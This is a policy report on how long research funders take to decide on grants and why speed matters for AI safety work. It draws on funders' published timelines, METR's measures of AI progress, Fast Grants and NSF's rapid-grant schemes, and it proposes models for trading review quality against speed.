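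### Signs of a slow fund

Applicants can often predict a delay. Part-time managers and a single person who approves everything are warning signs, particularly if the fund has recently become popular. A merger, a departing head or a note that staff have moved to other work are also warning signs. Rereading the application form can help too. The Long-Term Future Fund's form used to include a warning that the fund "may or may not" have the capacity to answer urgent applications in time. As the fund slowed, Bergal replaced this with a statement that it was low on capacity and advice to apply elsewhere too.

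If the fund publishes only an average, the applicant can ask how many applications are pending, how many the staff decided last month and how long the oldest has waited. A fund that cannot answer the last question may have lost track of some applications. An applicant with a fixed date should state it at the start and again after approval, because Coefficient Giving often needs at least a week's notice to speed up a payment.

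Once a fund misses a promised date, its next promise deserves less trust. A psychotherapist who applied to a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund on 20 October needed an answer by 24 November. The applicant paused other projects because of the managers' assurances, lost money, and sent 35 emails to three managers without settling the matter. It would have been safer to apply to a second funder in the first week and keep the other projects going until the money arrived.

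## Judging whether a delay is too long

Whether a funding delay is too long depends on how fast the result would lose its value. A mathematical proof may be worth as much next year as it is now, so a six-month wait can be reasonable. The same wait can be far too long for a test of a new AI model, which may be useless within a year.

### Targets and records

The table gives delays in months. A blank means that no published figure is available.

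| Funder | What the clock covers | Target | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, all proposals | Complete application to decision | 6.0 (mean) | 6.5 (mean) |
| UKRI, applicant chooses the subject | Application to decision | 3.0 (median) | 6.4 (median) |
| UKRI, targeted calls | Application to decision | 2.0 (median) | 4.2 (median) |
| Horizon Europe | Deadline to signed grant | 8.0 | 7.9 (mean) |
| Horizon Europe, two-stage calls | First round to signed grant | 14 | 17 |
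| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Full application to decision | 0.7–1.2 | At most 4.2 |
| UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | First application to decision | 1.8–2.3 | |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 safety call | Full proposal to decision | 2.0 | |
| Coefficient Giving, all 2024 grants | Start of formal approval to payment | | 0.7–2.5 (medians) |
| Long-Term Future Fund (now closed) | Application to decision | | 1.0 (median) |
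| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | Deadline to recommendations | 4.3–5.3 | |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Deadline to decision | 1.2–4.2 | |
| All of the above | Need for the work to start of research | | |

For the philanthropies that still take applications, the table lists target decision times but no record of actual ones, so applicants can't check whether these funders meet their targets. The last row is empty because none of them publishes its time to research.

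Three delays from this range are useful for comparison. Coefficient Giving's target is two months, and the NSF takes an average of six and a half months to make a decision. A project might wait 15 months in total if, on top of the NSF's average, it had to wait for a call, a contract and the search for staff.

### How fast AI is changing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can do, measured by how long a human expert takes to do them. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Before METR updated its chart in November 2026, the recent trend was for time horizons to double about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the time horizon roughly triples during an average NSF decision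 and grows more than 13-fold in 15 months.

Even expert forecasts can go out of date faster than a funder can decide. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. By early March, the successor Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

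That 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

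The doubling time of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

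AI may be progressing more slowly on real work than the four-month doubling on benchmarks suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections from June to October.

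AI progress on well-specified tasks seems to have sped up. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR staff estimated that its models were improving on such tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure gave a ratio of 1.9, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that including other developers' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

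The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests show more directly how quickly an evaluation can become too easy. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke into it in all 12 runs in November, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished.

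The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, and the simulation had a configuration error, so the result does not show what the public could do with them. The result was still useful because it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

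The institute could start building without applying for a grant. If an outside team had seen the need in mid-April, waited NSF's average time for a decision and then built the test in five months, it would have finished around the end of March 2027, more than four months after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A half-life for research results

A simple model makes these comparisons easier. Suppose a result loses half its value every *h* months. After a delay of *d* months:

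share of value left = 2^(−*d*/*h*)

| Half-life *h* | After 2 months | After 6.5 months | After 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 12 months | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 36 months | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

A project whose value halves every six months loses more than half of it while waiting for an average NSF decision, while one whose value halves every three years loses about an eighth. These shares do not depend on how long the research takes, as long as it takes the same time whether the money comes early or late.

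The half-life is a judgement, and two people can reasonably choose different numbers. One way to estimate it is to look at older results of the same kind. If a share *s* of them is still useful after *a* months, then:

*h* = *a* × ln 2 / ln(1/*s*)

If three out of ten tests from a year ago can still tell the best models apart, their half-life is about seven months. It helps to ask the people who use the results, since the researchers who produced them have a reason to think they are still valuable.

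A funder considering a test can also ask how far its hardest tasks are beyond current models. If those tasks are eight times as long as the ones models can do now, and the length models can handle doubles every four months, models will catch up in three doublings, or 12 months. If the funding decision takes two months and building the test takes five, the test will be useful for five months. With NSF's average decision time, it will be useful for about two weeks.

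The method used to build a test can stay useful after the test itself is out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, but only 39% on a new version built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. The gap may be partly due to the older vulnerabilities being in the model's training data. Whatever the cause, a grant that pays for regular new versions of a test should stay useful longer than one that pays for a fixed set of questions.

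Some results lose their value suddenly. If a regulator will decide on a certain date, evidence may be worth nearly as much a week before as a year before, and very little the day after. A deadline like this can change which fund is better. Suppose one fund always takes five months, and another decides 70% of applications within a month and the rest in 15 months. If the projects' value halves every six months, the first fund preserves 56% of it and the second 68%, although the second fund's average delay is slightly longer. But if the money is useless after six months, the first fund preserves all the value and the second only 70%.

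### How much quality to give up for speed

A fast process may choose worse projects. Let *Q* be the average quality of the projects a slow process chooses, meaning their value if the money arrived at once, and let *q* be the same for a fast process that saves *s* months. The fast process is better if:

*q* × 2^(−(*d* − *s*)/*h*) > *Q* × 2^(−*d*/*h*)

Dividing both sides by *Q* × 2^(−(*d* − *s*)/*h*) gives:

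*q*/*Q* > 2^(−*s*/*h*)

Cutting a decision from 6.5 months to 2 saves 4.5 months. If the value of research halves with every 12 months of delay, a 4.5-month delay leaves 2^(−0.375), or about 77%, of that value. The faster process is therefore better if it lowers the quality of the chosen projects by less than about 23%.

The total delay *d* drops out of the calculation, so only the months saved matter. A funder does not need to know how long a university will take to hire someone, as long as a faster decision lets the work start earlier.

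A funder can use the same calculation to work out how much it could spend to save time without lowering quality. On a £10 million programme with a half-life of 12 months, it could spend up to £2.3 million on extra staff and reviewers to save 4.5 months and still gain overall. For most funders, hiring a few more people would cost far less than that. If enough good grantmakers are available, hiring them is a safer way to save time than cutting the review.

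The break-even assumes that a bad project only wastes money. Some security research could help attackers if a careless team published its methods, so a poor choice might be worse than funding nothing. A funder should keep its safety checks for such work even when the half-life is short.

### Three projects

Suppose a team wants to test a newly released model for dangerous behaviour. Assuming that the work's value halves every six months seems generous, since a developer may replace the model in less than three. With a six-month half-life, the funder could accept choices up to 41% worse to save 4.5 months. With a three-month half-life, that figure rises to 65%, and waiting for an average NSF decision would leave 22% of the value. Even a two-month wait would leave only 63%, so this work suits a team that already has staff and money.

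A second team wants a year to study how a model represents its goals internally. The findings about that model will become outdated as developers replace it, but the methods may work on later models. With a half-life of 12 months, the break-even is the 23% calculated above. That could justify dropping a panel meeting, especially since reviewers struggle to rank strong proposals. The team could also lengthen the half-life by testing its methods on several models from the start.

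The third team is working on a mathematical theory of how to oversee systems more capable than their overseers. If its results have a half-life of three years, saving 4.5 months justifies losing only about 8% in quality. A careful review is easier to defend here, especially if the grant will last several years. But the funder should still cut any weeks the proposal spends waiting for someone to read it.

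The first project clearly needs speed, and the second would benefit from a moderately faster process. The third can wait unless someone needs the results by a particular date.

### Is funding too slow?

In the figures above, decisions on even UKRI's targeted calls typically take longer than METR's four-month doubling time. This seems to support Geoffrey Irving's warning that alignment research is moving too slowly, although a delay can exceed four months without doing much harm.

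Theory is the clearest example, because a theorem is still true after a new model comes out. It can nevertheless arrive too late to use. Suppose there is a constant chance *p* each year that the decisions it could have improved will be made without it. The expected value of the theory then falls with a half-life, in months, of:

*h* = 12 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − *p*)

A 20% chance each year that powerful AI arrives gives a half-life of about 37 months, and a 50% chance gives 12 months. Two funders who agree that a theory will last can therefore still disagree about its urgency if they expect powerful AI at different times. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself. Naam's figures from inside the companies point to a slower pace. If Mowshowitz's extrapolation is right, a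 three-year programme will be too late however quickly it is funded, so a funder should ask what it can deliver in its first six months.

Access to models can also be a bigger obstacle than money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, which used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The assessment depended on Anthropic's permission, and METR still did not get unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. A faster grant would not have changed that. If a company takes six months to approve access while a funder takes two months to decide, cutting the funder's time to one month does not let the research start sooner.

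Skilled people can also be hard to find, and slow funding makes this worse. A team usually can't make a firm job offer before it has the money, and a good candidate may accept another post while a panel is deciding. A funder can find out whether funding or hiring is holding up a project by asking applicants when they would start if the money arrived tomorrow. If they would start next week, the funder is causing the delay. If they would start in six months because they still have to find an engineer, the funder may help more by introducing candidates.

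Others may argue that AI tools now save researchers more time than funding delays take away. In early 2025, a trial by METR (2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic staff say internal models now make them about 12 times as productive.

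Research as a whole speeds up by less than that, because experiments still need computing power. In Cotra's simplest model, labour and computing power matter equally, so ten times the labour with the same computing power speeds up research by √10, or about 3.2 times. A one-year project would then take just under four months. This strengthens the case for faster funding, because if the funder still took six and a half months to decide on the grant, the team would spend longer waiting for the decision than doing the research.

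Outside researchers may gain less than this, since the Anthropic staff were describing models that the company uses internally. AI is also worse at some of the judgements that safety research needs. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The same tools also help companies build new models sooner. If progress doubles in speed, a 12-month half-life that depends on new models shrinks to six months, and NSF's average delay leaves 47% of the value instead of 69%.

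Flexible grants are a better answer to slow decisions. If a team may change its question after the award, it can drop one that has gone out of date and work on a current one. Suppose a project's subject has a half-life of 12 months, and the general chance of being too late gives a half-life of 36. The two rates of loss add up:

1/*h* = 1/12 + 1/36 = 1/9

With a combined half-life of nine months, a 6.5-month delay leaves 61% of the value. If the team can switch to an equally good new question without any loss, only the 36-month half-life applies, and 88% is left.

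Switching to a new question does not help anyone who needed the original one answered, such as a regulator waiting for tests of a particular model. The grant's terms may also make switching difficult. The Alignment Project, for example, pays after teams report on agreed milestones, so a team with a new question would probably have to renegotiate them first. If the funder expects plans to change, it has less reason to spend months reviewing the original plan. It could check the team's past work, its budget and any serious risks, then agree on the exact question when the money is ready.

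## Deciding on grants in days or weeks

In April 2020 a new private fund, Fast Grants, began paying for Covid-19 research within days of an application. Several later funds copied it, according to Asparouhova's *Early stage funding markets for science* (2023), and some AI safety funders now use similar methods. Funders that decide this quickly have to skip part of the usual process, such as a committee meeting or a second opinion.

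### Fast Grants

Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought of the fund in March 2020 and launched it about ten days later with the bioengineer Patrick Hsu. RealKM's *COVID-19 pandemic demonstrates both strength and weakness of science funding models* (2021) reports that they had found leading virologists waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus. The founders ran the fund through the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, so they did not have to set up a charity first.

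According to Borthwick's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (2022), the fund's application form took 30 minutes or less, and a panel of 20 biomedical researchers aimed to decide within 48 hours. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. Applicants had to be academic scientists already working on Covid-19, and their work had to be able to help within six months. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* adds that winners could spend the money as they liked but had to post their results as preprints, before peer review. Because many of these scientists already had a laboratory and staff, the fund avoided much of the delay that normally follows a grant.

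The founders had expected a few hundred applications at most, but received 4,000 serious ones in the first week, or 200 for each reviewer. At ten minutes per application, each reviewer would have needed 33 hours, even if only one person read each application. The fund allowed about two weeks in a later round.

A full set of dates is available for one Canadian grant. Jonathan Maguire, a paediatrician at the University of Toronto, applied on 6 April 2020, received a decision on 16 April and got the money on 20 April. The decision took ten days instead of two, but the whole process still took less than a tenth of the time NSF now takes, on average, just to decide.

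By January 2022 the fund had given more than $50 million to over 260 projects, according to Stiffman's *Quick grants from tech billionaires aim to speed up science research* (2023). One was SalivaDirect, the Yale saliva test whose developers could not get timely money from their own School of Public Health. US regulators authorised the test for emergency use in August 2020. The largest grant went to a trial of existing drugs, led by Edward Mills of McMaster University. The trial found that fluvoxamine, a common antidepressant, reduced hospital admissions among Covid-19 patients by up to 30%.

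The founders also surveyed the recipients. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* reports that 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. The article doesn't give the number of respondents. If a random 50 of the roughly 260 recipients had answered, the 64% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

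The main weakness is that recipients were guessing what would have happened without the money, and a larger sample would not fix that. They also had reasons to be generous to a fund that had just helped them. The fund rejected more than nine in ten applicants in its first year, and surveying them could have shown how often similar work went ahead anyway.

Infectious disease specialists doubted at the time that the fund's hasty review could produce well-designed studies, according to InfluenceWatch, a website about donors and advocacy groups, which cites *The Washington Post*. David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University, told Stiffman that some scientists saw projects like this as the technology industry applying its fixation with disruption to science. Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science welcomed the experiments but said that reformers of science often lack good evidence on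 whether their ideas work.

Fast Grants could not speed up university ethics boards, which worked at close to their normal pace. A team could have its money in two weeks and still be waiting for permission to recruit patients.

### Where each method saves time

A funder can combine several methods, and each shortens a different part of the total delay.

| Method | Stage it shortens | Main drawback |
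|---|---|---|
| Rolling applications | Wait for a call | Workload is hard to predict |
| Money committed in advance | Wait for a call | Some of it may sit unused |
| Short form | Preparation and decision | Reviewers may lack facts they need |
| Few reviewers | Decision | One person's opinion counts for more |
| Delegated authority | Decision | Fewer people can catch a mistake |
| Partial lottery | Decision | The better of two good proposals may lose |
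| Fixed terms or an existing host | Agreement | Little room to negotiate |
| Credits for computing | Obtaining computing power | Researchers depend on one supplier |

Rolling applications may also reduce the number of proposals. NISO's *Recent Trends in National Science Foundation Awards* (2023) reports that NSF received about 10% fewer proposals in 2021 than in 2018, largely because more of its directorates had dropped deadlines. Deadlines may push people to submit ideas that are not ready.

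A short form saves applicants a lot of work, but it can create work for reviewers. During the pandemic, the German Research Foundation limited one of its forms to five pages and did not ask about applicants' past work. Reviewers looked for that information themselves, so they took longer and knew more about some applicants than others. A form with three pages on the project and one on the team would probably have been quicker overall.

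Under delegated authority, a named official can approve a grant up to a set limit without asking a committee. If the committee meets once a month, this saves two weeks on average, even if its members would have approved the grant immediately.

Many quick funds also let a single enthusiastic reviewer, or champion, carry a proposal. Impetus Grants, a fund for research on ageing, tends to pay for a project if at least one reviewer strongly supports it. This helps unusual ideas, but it also lets through more weak ones. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 20% chance of loving a mediocre proposal. The chance that at least one does is:

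1 − 0.8³ = 49%

The chance that at least two do is only 10%. A fund that relies on champions should therefore expect more failures and keep its first grants small.

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws some or all of the winners at random from the rest. For example, a panel with 100 proposals and money for 20 could fund its ten clear favourites, reject 60, and draw the other ten winners from the remaining 30. The panel no longer has to rank the middle 30, where reviewers disagree most and their scores are least useful. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy use lotteries for some of their grants.

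A lottery also produces the kind of evidence that Nosek asked for. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so a funder that follows both groups can measure the effect of its grants. But a lottery needs a batch of proposals to draw from, and it is a poor way to fund an urgent test that only one applicant can carry out.

### RAPID, EAGER and the pandemic calls

NSF has made quick grants without outside review since 1990. Its first agency-wide scheme for these grants was Small Grants for Exploratory Research. A researcher usually talked to a programme officer, sent in a few pages and got a decision from that officer.

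Two newer schemes have replaced it: RAPID, for urgent events such as disasters, and EAGER, for untested ideas that might transform a field. Since December 2025, when NSF raised both limits by $100,000, a RAPID grant can be worth up to $300,000 over one year and an EAGER grant up to $400,000 over two. These limits include indirect costs. At the average university rate of 58%, applied to the whole direct budget, a $300,000 grant leaves about $190,000 for research.

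NSF's *RAPID responders* says the process takes "a matter of days". The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster science funding, says in *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023) that researchers usually get the money in less than a month. Neither description is a measured average, so an applicant with a fixed start date may want to ask the programme officer how long recent grants took.

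An AI safety researcher could apply to either scheme. A team that discovers a dangerous weakness in a newly released model might qualify for RAPID, particularly if the developer will soon withdraw the model. An untested way of monitoring AI agents would fit EAGER better. The published evaluations of NSF's quick grants cover disasters, the pandemic and early-stage science, so they don't show how well either scheme would work for AI safety.

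The pandemic was the largest test of RAPID. NSF spent $120.1 million on RAPID grants in 2020, up from $11.5 million in 2019. According to IFP, NSF's pandemic grants peaked in May 2020 and NIH's peaked in September. NIH spent about ten times as much in total, but the law requires peer review for most of its grants. A sample of 266 NIH Covid-19 grants from that year took an average of 151 days from funding announcement to award.

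The NIH's RADx-Tech programme, which paid companies to produce more Covid-19 tests, was much faster, even with outside reviewers. It took an average of 35 days to fund a successful application. When a proposal had gaps, the reviewers helped the applicant fill them instead of sending it back. They also worked 40-hour weeks for little or no pay, which few experts would do outside an emergency. A funder that wants this speed in normal times would have to pay its reviewers.

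The Dutch Research Council published a call for urgent data collection on a Friday, offering grants of up to €50,000, and by Tuesday it had enough applications to spend the whole budget. Its own staff checked each application as it arrived and approved those that met the minimum standard. The first-come, first-served rule favoured people who were free to write that weekend.

UKRI hoped to decide on pandemic research proposals within two to six weeks, but some decisions took longer. It had kept peer review while inviting applications on a wide range of subjects, and it received many that were weak or irrelevant. Japan and Taiwan had less trouble, partly because they could reuse procedures from earlier earthquakes and epidemics. Japan had modelled its emergency scheme on RAPID.

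Staff may not use a quick scheme even when they have one. A review in 2001 found that NSF's small exploratory grants took up about 0.6% of its budget, although officers could have spent 5%. Good Science Project's *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF* reports that RAPID and EAGER together stayed below 3% even in 2020. Its author runs a foundation that makes small grants, so he has an interest in the argument, but the shortfall is large. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) suggests that NSF may not have rewarded staff for taking risks.

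Draft rules from July 2026 could also slow these grants. Senior leaders would review NSF's funding recommendations, according to Cobb's *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (2026). If NSF applied this to RAPID, a programme officer could still judge a proposal in a few days, but the grant might then have to wait for the senior review.

### Quick money for AI safety

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes its speculation grants through a form of regranting, giving chosen individuals their own budgets and letting them make grants on their own judgement. It assesses their choices by estimating how much good extra money would do, as it does in its main round. The latest applicants to the 2026 main round needed an answer on a speculation grant within two weeks, and the grant could keep a project going until the main recommendations.

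The Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried regranting in 2022. Its staff reported that most of these grants went to projects they would not otherwise have known about, and that each grant took little of their time. But more than half of the regrantors made no grants in the first three months, so their budgets sat unused. A funder can reduce this problem by moving unspent money to active regrantors every few months.

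The Future Fund closed when FTX collapsed later that year, so nobody could follow the experiment for long. Its closure also shows the risk of relying on money committed in advance. Applicants could not quickly check whether the money behind a regrantor's budget was safe, and a team that had hired people because it was promised a grant could have been left unable to pay them.

Manifund, a non-profit that runs an online platform for charitable funding, now offers regranting for AI safety. Its regrantors choose projects, and its staff check the grants and make the payments. Project descriptions and much of the discussion are public, so outsiders can more easily notice if a regrantor is favouring friends.

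Two other funders save time in different ways. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes small rapid grants, mainly to people who have taken part in its courses. It already knows something about these applicants, but strangers with equally good ideas usually have to look elsewhere. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools donors' money in advance so that its manager can act on an opportunity without first raising money for it.

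A single deadline for all applicants can make a quick decision much less useful to those who apply early. In December 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline on 18 February 2024, so someone who applied on the opening day, 14 December, could have waited 94 days. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, and the programme is now mainly of historical interest.

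The philanthropic funder Astralis set a slower timetable for its autumn 2026 call, with a first reply in four weeks and a decision in eight. That is no faster than the UK AI Security Institute's target for its Challenge Fund. Eight weeks leaves more time to check a new organisation or a large budget, so it may suit a grant that pays several people for a year, but it would be too slow for a team that needs $5,000 of computing to finish an experiment within a month.

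| Scheme | What the clock covers | Time | Target or record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, first round | Application to decision | 2 days | Target |
| Fast Grants, Maguire's grant | Application to payment | 14 days | Record of one grant |
| RADx-Tech | Application to funding | 35 days | Average for winners |
| NIH, 266 Covid-19 grants | Funding announcement to award | 151 days | Average |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | Deadline to decision | 28 days | Target |
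| Astralis, autumn 2026 | Application to decision | 56 days | Target |

Some companies give researchers computing credits instead of money. Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, offered such grants in 2026. A company can add credits to a researcher's account without paying the university, which may avoid both the wait for a university account and the overhead that many universities charge on cloud computing.

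Credits cannot pay a salary, however, and they usually work only on the services of the company that provides them. They can also create a conflict of interest if the research might embarrass that company. Before starting, a team in that position should agree with the company in writing that the team can publish without its approval.

### How good are quick decisions?

The best evidence comes from NSF's old exploratory grants. The agency made 4,972 of them between 1990 and 2006, averaging about $54,000 each. Wagner and Alexander evaluated the scheme for NSF, using citations, interviews and a survey of more than 4,000 recipients, 80% of whom responded. They linked more than 10% of the projects to results that transformed a field. One early grant, for instance, helped researchers develop a way of reading DNA by passing it through a tiny pore.

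Two-thirds of the recipients who responded had used, or planned to use, their results in an ordinary NSF proposal. Of those known to have applied, 73% had won a grant and 9% were still waiting. NSF's usual success rate is far lower (26% in 2021), so outside reviewers evidently liked much of what the officers had chosen.

These results do not prove that quick selection works better than peer review. Wagner and Alexander had no comparison group, and they found many of their best cases by asking the researchers and the officers who had funded them. The recipients may also have been unusually able people who would have done well anyway. The evaluators saw the high success rate as a sign that officers were avoiding real risks. Still, if quick selection were much worse than peer review, fewer of these recipients would probably have gone on to win reviewed grants.

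IFP also gives encouraging examples from the pandemic, when RAPID helped pay for the Johns Hopkins Covid-19 dashboard and for work on vaccines. IFP argues that in a crisis a funder should be judged by its biggest successes, because one vaccine matters more than hundreds of average projects. This reasoning applies to AI safety only where failed projects do no harm, and some security research does harm when it fails.

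For such work, one serious worry about misuse should be enough to stop the grant until a specialist has looked at it, even if a single enthusiastic reviewer may have shown that the idea is worth trying.

Favouritism is harder to detect. A reviewer with ten minutes for an application is likely to rely on familiar names, and a large share of Fast Grants' money went to people at the top 20 institutions, though this may partly reflect who was already working on coronaviruses. Asparouhova argues that regrantors have a reputation to protect and are no more likely to favour friends than other grantmakers. That may be true when their choices are public, but regrantors risk much less when their choices are private. In a field as small as AI safety, a rule against funding anyone a regrantor knows would exclude many of the best candidates. A more practical rule would require regrantors to declare any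 shared employer, home or financial interest, and to get a second person's approval in those cases.

Applicants with less time to plan also miss some problems they would otherwise have noticed. ZonMw, the Dutch health research funder, cut the time for writing proposals from two or three months to two weeks, and some of the winners later had to change their plans because of unforeseen difficulties. This may be acceptable for a small grant, as long as the funder lets the team change its plan without a new application.

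Many quick grants are also too small and short to build a team. NSF's exploratory grants trained few students because researchers did not have time to recruit them and finish the work. Recipients of rapid grants told Asparouhova that they had to think about their next source of money almost as soon as the first arrived. NSF takes an average of six and a half months to decide on an ordinary grant, and its award office takes another month. A team that wants an ordinary grant to follow a one-year RAPID grant without a gap therefore has to apply in the fifth month, perhaps before it has any results.

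A quick grant can still strengthen the next application. Both Maguire and John Bell, a scientist in Ottawa who turned his cancer research towards a Covid-19 vaccine, later won money from Canada's national health research funder. Bell used data that Fast Grants had paid for. Mills first received a smaller grant through the fund, which let the funders see the team at work before they risked more money on the drug trial.

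### Setting up a fast route in a public body

A public body can make quick grants without giving up accountability if it does most of the checking before an urgent proposal arrives. It should first find out what the law allows. NSF can let its own staff decide, while a funder that must use outside reviewers could keep a panel ready, as RADx-Tech did.

Before opening the scheme, the body should settle these points:

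- **Purpose.** It should define urgency by the loss from waiting, for example if the result would lose half its value within a year. A narrow subject keeps the number of applications manageable, and a short call with staff can stop unsuitable ones before anyone writes them.
- **Money.** It should set aside a fixed sum, perhaps 2% of the programme's budget, and return what is left to the ordinary calls near the end of the year. It should keep about a third of this sum for extending the projects that go well.
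- **Authority.** A named official should be able to approve grants up to a limit such as £100,000, with a deputy for holidays. Larger grants and declared conflicts of interest should need a second signature.
- **Reviewers.** The body should recruit about a dozen experts in advance, pay them to be available for two weeks at a time, and record their interests when they join. At least two should be able to judge whether publishing a method could help attackers.
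- **Contracts.** It should publish standard terms and ask likely hosts to accept them before they apply. It can check the legal status and finances of these hosts once a year instead of once per grant, and pay small organisations in advance.

With this in place, a grant could follow the timetable below.

| Day | Step (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher calls the funder, and staff say whether the idea qualifies |
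| 2 | The researcher sends a four-page form |
| 3–6 | Two experts send short written opinions, while staff check for conflicts and misuse |
| 7 | The official decides and writes a paragraph of reasons |
| 10 | The host signs the standard agreement |
| 14 | The funder makes the first payment |

This timetable works only for a team that can start with the staff it has. If the team still has to hire someone, the funder should ask what work can begin in the meantime and set the first payment to cover that work.

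Once the grants are running, the body can do the checks that would have slowed the decision. It should publish each award within a month, with the amount, the official's reasons and any conflict of interest. An auditor who did not help choose the grants should examine a random sample every year. If one grant in ten has an undeclared conflict, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them:

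1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

The body should also compare the results with those of its ordinary grants. Technopolis' *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme* describes a fair way to do this. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council chose projects from anonymous two-page applications and a presentation. Senior academics then compared the results of these projects with those of standard grants, without knowing which were which. An AI safety funder could ask people who use the research, such as government testers, to make a similar blind comparison.

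Finally, staff should record the date of every step and which urgent proposals they sent to an ordinary call instead. If most of the money is unspent after six months, as happened with NSF's quick grants, the body should ask its officials why they are not using the money before concluding that nobody needs it.

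## Funding teams so that they need not keep applying

Even a fund that pays within two weeks requires a new application for every question, and its money is of little use if nobody is free to start work. A funder can avoid both problems with block funding, which pays for a team for several years and lets the team choose its projects. The wait for a call, the application, the decision, the agreement and most of the hiring then happen once instead of for every project.

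The researchers also get some time back. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed 4,175 US professors, who on average spent 9% of their working time raising money, or about four and a half hours of a 50-hour week.

A team that already exists can make these savings at once. If there is no suitable team, the funder first has to find someone able to lead one. That person then has to register an organisation, appoint a board, open a bank account and recruit the first staff, which can easily take longer than an ordinary grant.

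### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation, or FRO, is a temporary non-profit with a full-time team that builds one defined tool, dataset or method for other researchers to use. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the idea in a 2020 policy memo, after working on it with colleagues at MIT. In 2021, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a US non-profit that sets up FROs. They limited the first FROs to 10–30 full-time employees, $20–50 million and three to seven years, according to their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*. An earlier description, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, allowed up to $100 million.

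| | Who does the work | How long it lasts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | 10–30 full-time employees | 3–7 years, set at the start | One defined tool, dataset or method, for public use |
| University centre | Mostly professors with other duties, and their students | Often renewable | Papers and trained researchers |
| Start-up | Full-time employees | As long as it can earn or raise money | A product to sell |
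| Permanent institute | Full-time employees | No planned end | Research on a broad subject |

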